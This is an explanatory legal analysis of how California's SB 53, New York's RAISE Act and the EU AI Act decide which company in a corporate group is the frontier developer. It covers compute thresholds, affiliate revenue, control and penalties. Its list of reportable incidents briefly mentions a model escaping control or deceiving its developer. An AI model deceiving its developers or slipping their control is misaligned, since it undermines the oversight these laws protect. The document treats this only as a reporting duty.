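# Who counts as the frontier developer under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

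## The three laws and what depends on being covered

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that puts safety duties on the companies behind the most powerful AI models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, its bill number. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU's rules are one chapter of a much broader statute, the AI Act. Before anyone can judge whether a company has met these duties, they have to work out which company has them. That is easy when one corporation trains, owns and sells a model, but harder when a corporate group splits those jobs among several companies or when one firm builds on another firm's model.

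### Compute, fine-tuning and company groups

All three laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is slightly above the threshold in both state laws, which define a frontier model as a general model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations.

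The EU's thresholds are lower. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to a stricter class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore in the EU's stricter class but outside both state laws.

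The compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change or specialise what it does, also counts toward the state threshold. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) adds to the original run "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, and California's wording is the same. If a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on later training, it has a frontier model, though neither stage alone would have produced one. The law firm Cooley points this out to developers in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Commission guidelines apply a separate test to a company that modifies somebody else's model, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

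A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, usually by owning most or all of the shares. Two subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies. Each company is a separate legal person with its own assets, contracts and debts, and a duty that falls on one does not pass to the others merely because they share an owner. Courts make exceptions for some parents, and statutes can make others. Both state laws do so through the term "affiliate", which covers a company's controllers, the companies it controls and the companies that share a controller with it. Affiliates' revenues count towards the $500 million threshold for a "large" frontier developer.

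In a hypothetical group, ParentCo owns all the shares in LabCo and ProductCo. LabCo employs the researchers and trains the model, and ProductCo signs up customers and sells them access. The three companies are affiliates but separate legal persons. A duty on whoever trained the model would fall on LabCo, while a duty on whoever sells it under its own name would, at first sight, fall on ProductCo. ParentCo may hold most of the group's money even though it has not trained or sold anything.

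### Where each law stands

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties have applied since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), what remains for 2027 is mostly the government's own work, such as anonymised annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower disclosures. The enacted text, copied unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's three main definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend any changes. Only the legislature could enact them.

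New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after securing lawmakers' agreement to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, most of it close to California's wording. It also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after signing to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day was 19 March 2026, so on paper the old text seems to have been in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

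To prepare for January, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's financial regulator, opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers' duties may also grow, because the amended act lets the department's new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may seek a leading role like the one it already has in cybersecurity.

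New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. SB 53 has no such exemption. It also has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state statutes don't apply outside the state. Congress could preempt both laws, and in March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so.

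In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Many summaries of the RAISE Act still describe the text that the amendment replaced. One on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, gives the old test: more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, or a model that a developer made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) for more than $5 million. Under that test, LabCo's position depended on its compute spending, not its group's revenue. The amendment dropped the cost figures and the distillation rule. It also removed an annual independent audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A summary that presents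 any of these as current law is out of date.

Some statute databases also still show old text from the RAISE Act. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) has the old provision on scope, marked as effective on 19 March 2026, but scope is in section 1425 of the current act. The index page in Public.Law's *Article 44-B Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* lists section 1422 as "Violations", but the site's page for that section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, has the current text on incident reporting. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is probably by section number. If the penalties are in section 1427, the text is the new one.

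### Duties and penalties by class

Both state laws put a short list of duties on every frontier developer and a longer one on large frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in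 a single incident. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. California's list has the same ten. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.

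New York adds a registration duty that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement about its names, offices and owners and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes.

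The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their own systems, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 101 sets the fines.

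| Class of company | Safety framework | Transparency report or documentation | Incident reports | Risk assessments and filings | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier developer that is not large | None | Basic transparency report | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | None in the act's penalty section |
| California: large frontier developer | Publish, follow and review yearly | Basic report plus summaries of risk assessments | Same as above | Summaries on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
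| New York (from 1 January 2027): frontier developer that is not large | None | Basic transparency report | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | None in the act's penalty section |
| New York (from 1 January 2027): large frontier developer | Publish, follow and review yearly | Basic report plus summaries of risk assessments | Same as above | Summaries on internal use, on a similar schedule; disclosure statement and fee | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures, plus any fees owed |
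| EU: provider of a general-purpose model | None | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training-data summary | None | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: provider of a systemic-risk model | No separate document under the Act itself | Same as above | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; keep the model secure | Same as above |

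In both states, smaller frontier developers have duties, but the penalty sections cover only large ones. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows the attorney general to sue for a civil penalty "where a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document". The other three grounds also apply to large frontier developers: making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with their own framework. The section does not mention smaller frontier developers, and it rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act. Davis Polk, another law firm, likewise says the attorney general can enforce certain obligations against large frontier developers.

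California's version works the same way. "A large frontier developer" is again the subject of all four grounds, and only the attorney general may bring the case, both in the enacted bill and in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists injunctive and declaratory relief among New York's remedies, but section 1427 as enacted provides only for money penalties.

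The classification decides which duties apply and whether the state can penalise a breach. Suppose LabCo deploys two frontier models without transparency reports and then fails to report an incident, and each omission counts as one violation. If the group's revenues last year were $600 million, LabCo faces penalties of up to $3 million in California and, once the RAISE Act is in force, up to $7 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two). If they were $450 million, LabCo has still broken the same provisions but faces no penalty under either law's penalty section.

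California's whistleblower rules, which SB 53 put in the Labor Code, bind every frontier developer whatever its revenue. An employee who works on safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue, seek an injunction and recover legal fees. The amended New York act has no equivalent. New York's daily penalty for disclosure failures, which the regulator imposes itself, applies to "any person" who operates "a large frontier model" without a current filing, but the act doesn't define "large frontier model". The penalty presumably reaches only large frontier developers, since only they have to file, but the wording leaves some room for argument. Both state laws also preserve remedies under existing law, so a prosecutor might try to use a general statute on unfair or deceptive business practices against a smaller developer, though that use would be new and uncertain.

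The AI Act has no such gap, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine any provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its revenue. The maximum fines are also much larger than under the two state laws. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

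## The state laws' test: who trained the model or initiated its training

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier developer in the same words, as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to take it past 10^26 operations. California's version is in Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53's definitions, and New York's is in section 1420, on the New York State Senate's site. The definition doesn't mention owning a model, selling it or running it for customers. Most of the hard cases depend on what "initiated" or "has used" means, or on how many companies can count as one "person".

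### Finished runs and planned ones

A company has trained a frontier model, whether or not it releases it, if its own staff ran the training and the training used a total of more than 10^26 operations. If LabCo keeps such a model for its own researchers, it is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, which roughly means making it available to outsiders.

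A bank that buys access to the model and builds a customer-service assistant on it has not trained anything, so it is not a frontier developer under either law. ProductCo, which only sells, is not one either. Summaries sometimes miss this distinction. Jeffrey Glassman's *California's SB 53: A New Era of Frontier AI Transparency and Accountability*, a law-firm blog post, describes SB 53 as aimed at large companies, including any that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". Deploying a model triggers duties for a company that is already a frontier developer but doesn't make a company one, whereas fine-tuning can if it uses enough compute.

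The words "initiated" and "intends to use" cover training runs still in progress. Suppose LabCo starts a run on 1 March, expects it to take 2 × 10^26 operations, and has done 3 × 10^25 of them by 1 April. LabCo is already a frontier developer on 1 April, because it has initiated the training and intends to use enough compute. However, both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and on 1 April no such model exists. Read strictly, that definition would mean nobody could be a frontier developer until the run had crossed the threshold. That reading would make "intends to use" redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

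The timing matters most in New York, where a large frontier developer may not even develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If LabCo's group has enough revenue to make LabCo a large developer, LabCo would need to file before 1 March.

It is less clear whether a plan to train a model is enough. "Initiated" suggests that something must have begun, so a board paper or a contract for chips probably doesn't qualify. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025 and the closest thing to an official explanation, suggests a broader reading. It paraphrases the definition to cover anyone who "has trained, or plans to train" such a model, so long as the necessary compute is available to them. Under that paraphrase, a company with a firm plan and a finished data centre would qualify before training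 started. California courts do consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but the enacted wording should count for more here, because the analysis leaves out "initiated", adds a condition about access to compute that isn't in the bill, and was based on amendments less than a week old.

Law firms have added little on this point. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* all repeat the phrase about initiating training when setting out who must comply, without explaining it.

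SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training" of a model, or fine-tunes one on a large enough scale, as Kilpatrick Townsend quotes it. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 already had "trained, or initiated the training of", according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but it did not yet have the clause on intended compute. New York's original act applied to a company that "has trained at least one frontier model", in the wording that Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* quotes, so New York seems to have taken "initiated" from California when it rewrote the act.

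The July draft also let California's attorney general update the definition by regulation. The aims it listed for those updates included letting companies work out before training whether the law would apply to them, and letting outsiders verify who falls within the law. A test based on intended compute serves the first aim well but the second poorly, since only the company knows how long it intends to keep training.

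A developer's status can also change with its plans. If LabCo sets out to use 8 × 10^25 operations and then decides to continue to 1.1 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, or at the latest when it crosses the threshold. More oddly, if LabCo plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but gets disappointing results and stops for good at 4 × 10^25, it drops out of the definition on the plain words, assuming it has no other frontier model, because it no longer "intends" to cross the threshold.

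However, SB 53's main provisions are in California's Business and Professions Code, and section 14 of that code provides that the present tense includes the past and future tenses (Justia, *2009 California Business and Professions Code*). *General Guidance in Reading the Business and Professions Code* (Micheli, 2022) still listed this rule among the code's main rules of interpretation. "Intends" could then include "intended", and LabCo would remain a frontier developer because of a model it never finished. But under section 8, these rules don't apply where the context requires otherwise, and a court would probably find that it does here.

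### Who counts as a "person"

New York's definition of "person" includes individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, companies, committees and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Several companies working together can therefore be one person, and so one frontier developer, even if none of them would qualify alone. The word "nongovernmental" appears to exclude public bodies, so a federal laboratory that trained a frontier model would probably not be a frontier developer in New York.

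SB 53 uses the word "person" to define both "frontier developer" and "affiliate", but it doesn't define "person". The opening sections of the Business and Professions Code, where a definition might be expected, don't define it either. Sections 1 to 30, in Justia's 2009 text, explain other words, including "county", "oath", "board" and "license". The code sometimes defines "person" for a single chapter. The definition in its unfair competition chapter, which Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201* reproduces, includes corporations, firms, partnerships and "other organizations of persons", but it applies only within that chapter.

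The closest things to a general definition of "person" are in other codes. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 14*, "person includes a corporation as well as a natural person". The Government Code's definition, in Counsel Stack's *California § 17* (2026), also lists firms, associations, partnerships, limited liability companies and business trusts. Neither definition governs SB 53, because each applies to its own code, but a court would almost certainly borrow one of them. A law with a $500 million revenue test cannot sensibly be read as applying only to human beings, so LabCo is a "person" whether it is a corporation or a limited liability company.

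Neither definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so borrowing one wouldn't add that phrase to SB 53. The phrase does appear in California's Political Reform Act, which regulates lobbying and campaign money and defines "person" in almost exactly New York's words (Justia, *CA Govt Code § 82047*, 2025). A company could therefore argue that SB 53's drafters had the wording available and chose to leave it out.

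That argument is weaker than it looks, because California's definitions of "person" vary for no obvious reason. CalCorporateLaw's *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017), a lawyer's blog post, lists five definitions from the Corporations Code alone. One covers only corporations and natural persons, while another, for general partnerships, also covers joint ventures and governments. The blogger could find no legislative purpose behind the differences.

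SB 53 also has a partial substitute, a rule dating from 1937. Section 16 of the Business and Professions Code, in Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (2026), reads: "The singular number includes the plural, and the plural the singular." Under this rule, "a person who has trained" a frontier model can be read as "persons who have trained" one.

"Person" cannot simply mean a whole corporate group in either state. Both laws count a frontier developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", and if the group were already one person, there would be no affiliates within it to add. New York's phrase about acting in concert must therefore depend on what the companies do together, not just on whether they share an owner.

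### Four arrangements

*A parent orders the run.* ParentCo decides on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and pays for the computing power, and LabCo's engineers carry it out. LabCo trained the model and is a frontier developer on any reading. The best reading is that ParentCo is one too. "Initiate" ordinarily means to cause something to begin, and ParentCo caused the training to begin. It also used the computing power, at its own expense and through a company it controls. "Initiated" also suits a company that only gives the order, which SB 1047's "performs" would have described awkwardly.

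On the rival reading, "initiated" is about time. It covers the company doing the training before the training is finished, and was never meant to add a second company. The Assembly committee's paraphrase, "has trained, or plans to train", supports this reading because it refers to the same activity in the past and in the future. ParentCo could add that the compute clause requires that "the person has used" the computing power, and that LabCo, a separate legal person, used it.

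Whether a parent initiated the training would depend on the facts. A parent that approves an annual budget and hears about the run afterwards probably didn't. If its executives set the run's size and start date, and it signed the contract for the chips, it would struggle to deny that it did. A ParentCo that won this argument would not itself be subject to the duties and penalties, but both laws would still apply to the group because LabCo would remain a frontier developer.

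*Two sister companies share the run.* ParentCo owns a second lab, LabTwo. LabCo and LabTwo each supply 6 × 10^25 operations to a single model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The model is a frontier model because the definition is based on the total operations used to train it. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so if each company is counted separately, the model has no frontier developer.

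New York's definition of "person" closes this gap. LabCo and LabTwo are acting in concert, and together they have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. They might reply that an informal group has no website for publishing a report and no bank account for paying a penalty, so the legislature must have meant groups with some legal standing of their own. The text weighs against this reading because it lists groups separately from organizations. Presumably each member would answer for the group's duties, though the act does not set out how.

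In California, the best reading applies the singular-and-plural rule, so that LabCo and LabTwo are together "persons" who have trained a frontier model and used enough computing power to do it. The companies could reasonably argue that the rule lets SB 53 apply to several qualifying persons at once but doesn't let the state combine persons who each fall short. They could also point out that the revenue test expressly includes affiliates while the compute test does not, a difference courts often treat as deliberate. The plural reading still seems better, because otherwise any group could avoid SB 53 by splitting a run between two subsidiaries, but this is a much closer call than in New York. If ParentCo planned the joint run, the state could also argue that ParentCo initiated the training and intended to use the full 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

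A 1979 exchange of letters shows what evidence of concerted action might look like. Michael Roster, a lawyer for a holding company, asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission whether three of its subsidiaries could file a single lobbying report. Two had identical officers and ran almost as one business, and the third mainly provided support services to them. Roster argued that they were a "group of persons acting in concert" under the Political Reform Act. Eichman (1979), a member of the commission's staff, allowed the joint filing on the facts presented but did not adopt Roster's reasoning, so the letter is weak authority. It also concerned companies that wanted to count as one. Still, a New York regulator would probably look for similar facts, such as shared officers, shared staff and common instructions.

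The Fair Political Practices Commission's gift rule treats a parent company and a subsidiary in which it owns more than 50 percent as a single source, unless the two decided independently to make the gifts. The RAISE Act has no such presumption, so the state would have to show that the companies acted together.

*A customer commissions a model.* An insurer pays an outside lab to build a general model to the insurer's requirements, and the lab uses 2 × 10^26 operations. The lab is a frontier developer because it trained the model. The insurer probably isn't, so long as it let the lab decide how to build the model, because it asked for a result and neither used computing power for training nor decided how much to use.

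The rival reading again relies on "initiated". Without the insurer's order there would have been no run, and the insurer's money paid for the compute. This argument becomes persuasive if the contract requires a run above 10^26 operations, or if the insurer rents the machines and can order the run to stop. The insurer would then be in much the same position as ParentCo. It owns no shares in the lab, but the definition doesn't depend on share ownership.

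The EU's wording somewhat supports the insurer's position. The AI Act's definition of a provider expressly includes a company that has a model developed for it. SB 53 has no equivalent phrase, even though the Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill draws on the AI Act. That suggests the drafters didn't mean to cover customers, although they may have chosen "initiated" to do so.

Suppose LabCo rents a cluster of chips from a cloud company and uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on it. The cloud company keeps the power on and replaces broken parts. On the best reading, only LabCo is a frontier developer, because it started the training and used the computing power. One could argue that the cloud company also "has used" the computing power, since the operations ran on its hardware, but it used that hardware to serve a customer and had no model of its own to train.

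SB 1047 also suggests that the cloud company is not the developer. That bill would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model, with separate penalties starting at $50,000, according to the committee's September analysis. These duties were separate from those on developers, which would have made little sense if renting out machines already made a company a developer. SB 53 has no equivalent duties.

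New York could try to treat the cloud company and LabCo as a group acting in concert. An ordinary rental contract is a weak basis for that, because each side pursues its own business. The case would be stronger if the cloud company went beyond supplying machines and lent engineers to the training run, helped design the model and took a share of the income from it.

The July draft gave the attorney general power to make rules, but the final law did not, so no California agency can settle these questions by redefining the term. New York's new office is better placed to do so because it can write rules. From 1 January 2028 it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, under the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the 2026 amendment.

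### New York's territorial limit and university exemption

A company can meet the definition of a frontier developer and still have no duties under New York's RAISE Act, because section 1425 covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The original act had the same wording, as Counsel Stack's copy of the old section shows.

The RAISE Act's test applies to each model, regardless of where the company has its headquarters. Suppose LabCo trains its model in Texas and has no office or staff in New York, but ProductCo sells access to the model to customers in Manhattan. The model is deployed partly in New York, so LabCo has to comply as its frontier developer even though it made none of the sales. The act would not apply to a second frontier model that LabCo used only inside its Texas offices.

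The words "in part" make the territorial limit easy to meet. If a few researchers work on the training from a New York office, the company arguably develops the model partly in the state. The word "operating" is broader still, because section 1425 doesn't specify who must operate the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone runs it in New York, the act's plain words could cover the model whatever the developer intended, though a developer with no other link to New York might well challenge the state's power to regulate it. The limit therefore mostly excludes models that are kept inside a company with no relevant work in New York.

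The section on disclosure statements contains a drafting error. Its opening ban applies to a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part" in New York, but the daily penalty for having no current statement covers only doing so "in part". Read literally, this exempts a company that does everything in New York from the daily penalty, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

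The exemption for universities is narrow. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026) limits it to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", and only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. Columbia could train a frontier model for research without having any duties under the act. If it then sold access to businesses, the exemption would probably not cover the sales. Stanford gets no exemption because it is in California, so the act would apply to a Stanford research model that people used in New York. A start-up founded by Columbia professors would not be exempt either, because it isn't a university.

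Section 1426 also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its associated institute, which are part of a state programme for AI research. This exemption has no "to the extent" clause, so it seems to cover everything they do.

The act doesn't settle whether a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model jointly with an exempt university. If a company and a New York university each put 6 × 10^25 operations into one model, the university has no duties under the act so long as its part is academic research. But the exemption doesn't remove the university's compute from the model's total. The state could argue that the company belongs to a group that has trained a frontier model and, as the only member without an exemption, must carry out the group's duties. The company would reply that an exempt university can't help make somebody else a frontier developer.

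SB 53 has no exemption for academic research, so a private university such as Stanford would be a frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The public University of California's status is less certain because it depends on whether "person", which SB 53 doesn't define, includes a public body. Some definitions of "person" in the Corporations Code list governments, while the Government Code's general definition doesn't.

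## Affiliates and the $500 million revenue test

The revenue test for large frontier developers counts the gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates together. California and New York both define an affiliate, in the same words, as a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Counsel Stack reproduces California's definition, and the New York State Senate reproduces New York's.

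### Adding up the revenue

The calculation starts with the frontier developer, which in the example group is LabCo because it trained the model. LabCo's affiliates are everyone connected to it by control. These are ParentCo and anyone who controls ParentCo, any companies that LabCo controls, and ProductCo and every other company with the same ultimate owner. Control through a chain of holding companies also counts. LabCo is a large frontier developer if its gross revenues and those of its affiliates for the preceding calendar year total more than $500 million.

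The group's combined revenue changes only LabCo's class. ParentCo and ProductCo contribute revenue, but that doesn't make either of them a frontier developer. LabCo is the company that has to publish the safety framework and that the attorney general could sue for not publishing it. ParentCo may be a frontier developer if it ordered the training run, regardless of its revenue. If the group has a second lab with its own frontier model, both labs are large frontier developers, because the same group revenue counts toward each.

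Some summaries of the revenue test leave out affiliates. Goodwin describes large frontier developers as those "with annual gross revenues of more than $500 million". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also omits affiliates at one point in its September 2025 analysis, although its list of definitions includes them. A lab that exceeds $500 million only when its affiliates' revenues are counted would misclassify itself if it relied on either description.

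Neither act defines "gross revenues". The term ordinarily means what a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs, so a group that loses money can still be far above the threshold. Money that investors put into a company is not revenue. Neither act limits the total to revenue from AI or revenue earned in the state, so LabCo would be in the stricter class if ParentCo took in $600 million from shoe shops in Europe. If ParentCo controls a retailer through a 60 percent stake, all of the retailer's sales count, because neither act scales down revenue for partial ownership.

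Sales within the group are harder to count. Suppose LabCo charges ProductCo $200 million for access to the model, and ProductCo sells that access to customers for $350 million. The revenue in their separate accounts adds up to $550 million, which is above the threshold. Consolidated accounts, which treat a group as one business and cancel out sales between its members, would show $350 million. The lower figure is probably right here, because the test is what the companies "collectively had" and only $350 million came from outside the group. A prosecutor could cite the word "gross" to argue for the higher figure. New York's regulator could settle the point with a rule.

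Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a lab's class also lags behind its current revenue. If LabCo's group earns $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, LabCo stays in the lighter class until the end of 2027. A company whose financial year ends in June must recalculate its revenue by calendar year.

### Three labs

Suppose LabCo earned $40 million last year and its whole group, including LabCo, earned $3 billion. The group's revenue is above the $500 million threshold, so LabCo is a large frontier developer, with the same duties as a lab that earned the $3 billion itself.

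Suppose an independent lab has raised $4 billion from investors, none of whom controls it, and earned $20 million in revenue last year. It is not a large frontier developer, so it needs no safety framework.

By a rough calculation, that lab could afford 28 training runs of 10^26 operations each. If it rents chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, at $2 an hour per chip, one run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to do research before selling anything, is a real example of such a lab. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product, though it has not said how much compute its models use.

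*A shareholder with another business.* Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. X and xAI were separate companies until they merged in March 2025. Neither state law was in force then, but suppose both had been, and that xAI was already a frontier developer at the start of 2025. The revenue test would then use 2024 revenue.

If Musk controlled both companies, X was xAI's affiliate and X's revenue counts toward the $500 million. In its last annual report as a listed company, Twitter reported revenue of $5.08 billion for 2021. X has not published accounts since, but its revenue would have had to fall by about 90 percent to drop below $500 million, and press estimates suggest it fell by roughly half. xAI would therefore have been a large frontier developer regardless of what it earned from its own models. X made most of its money from advertising,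 but the test counts an affiliate's revenue whatever its business.

Musk's control of X is hard to dispute, since he led the purchase and took the company private. There is also a strong case that he controlled xAI, as its founder, chief executive and largest shareholder. His control of Tesla is less clear, because he ran it with a much smaller share of the votes. Tesla's revenue in 2024 was nearly $98 billion, so if X had never existed, xAI's classification could have depended on whether Musk controlled Tesla.

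### What counts as control

Neither act defines "control", but their definition of "affiliate" is almost word for word the one in the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405. That rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or in some other way. California's Corporations Code uses much the same test, as does the cybersecurity regulation issued by New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the RAISE Act. Courts usually give a familiar legal phrase its familiar meaning when a legislature borrows it, so they would probably apply this test to both acts.

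Under this test, a person or company with more than half the votes nearly always has control, and one with fewer may have it. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the telecoms company Alcatel controlled Lynch Communication Systems with 43.3 percent of its shares, because Lynch's board had deferred to Alcatel on business decisions. In 2018, another Delaware court refused to dismiss a claim that Musk controlled Tesla with 22.1 percent. Both cases concerned a controlling shareholder's duties to other shareholders, so they are only a guide to what "control" means in a safety law.

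Other statutes give percentages, which vary widely. New York's Insurance Law presumes control at 10 percent of the votes, but the shareholder can rebut this. The federal Bank Holding Company Act sets the threshold at 25 percent of any class of voting shares. Delaware changed its company law in 2025 so that, in lawsuits over controlling shareholders' deals, a person with less than a third of the votes counts as a controller only if they can choose a majority of the board. A court could look to any of these for guidance, but it would have little reason to apply one statute's percentage to another statute that doesn't give one.

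Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, has proposed a control test for AI developers that includes a fixed voting threshold. His draft federal bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), treats one company as controlling another if it holds at least 25 percent of the votes, can choose most of the board, or has a "controlling influence" in some other way. This closely resembles the banking test. It gives a definite answer for anyone with 25 percent or more, but smaller shareholders would still have to argue about influence. A company can also have as many as four controllers at once, each with a quarter of the votes and none able to run it alone.

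Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows how the two approaches differ. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27 percent of the new operating company, and that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would hold about 26 percent and the right to appoint its directors. If control means the power to direct management, the Foundation controlled the operating company and Microsoft probably didn't. Microsoft had considerable bargaining power through its contracts for cloud computing and for the use of OpenAI's models, but a major supplier or customer does not normally direct the other company's management. Under Ball's draft, Microsoft would have been an affiliate if its shares carried at least 25 percent of the votes, regardless of who appointed the directors.

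OpenAI's class under the state laws doesn't depend on whether an investor's revenue counts, because its own revenue is far above $500 million. The question would matter for a lab with $40 million in revenue whose founder appoints the board and whose biggest investor is a technology company with 27 percent of the votes. Under the power-to-direct test, the investor's revenue probably doesn't count, so the lab would not be large. If the state laws used Ball's 25 percent rule, the lab would be large. Even without a percentage rule, giving the investor extra rights would strengthen the state's case for counting its revenue. A veto over a sale of the company is a common investor protection and probably not enough, but a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive might be.

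New York's definition of "person" includes groups acting in concert. If three investors each own 20 percent of a lab and have agreed to vote together, the group has 60 percent and arguably controls the lab, so the investors' revenues would count toward the $500 million test. This argument would be harder to make in California.

The New York regulator may not learn of such arrangements. Cooley notes that the disclosure statement must identify certain beneficial owners, which would help the regulator check who controls a lab. But only large frontier developers have to file one, so a lab won't file if it decides that its main investor doesn't control it and that it is therefore not large.

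### How the two states arrived at $500 million

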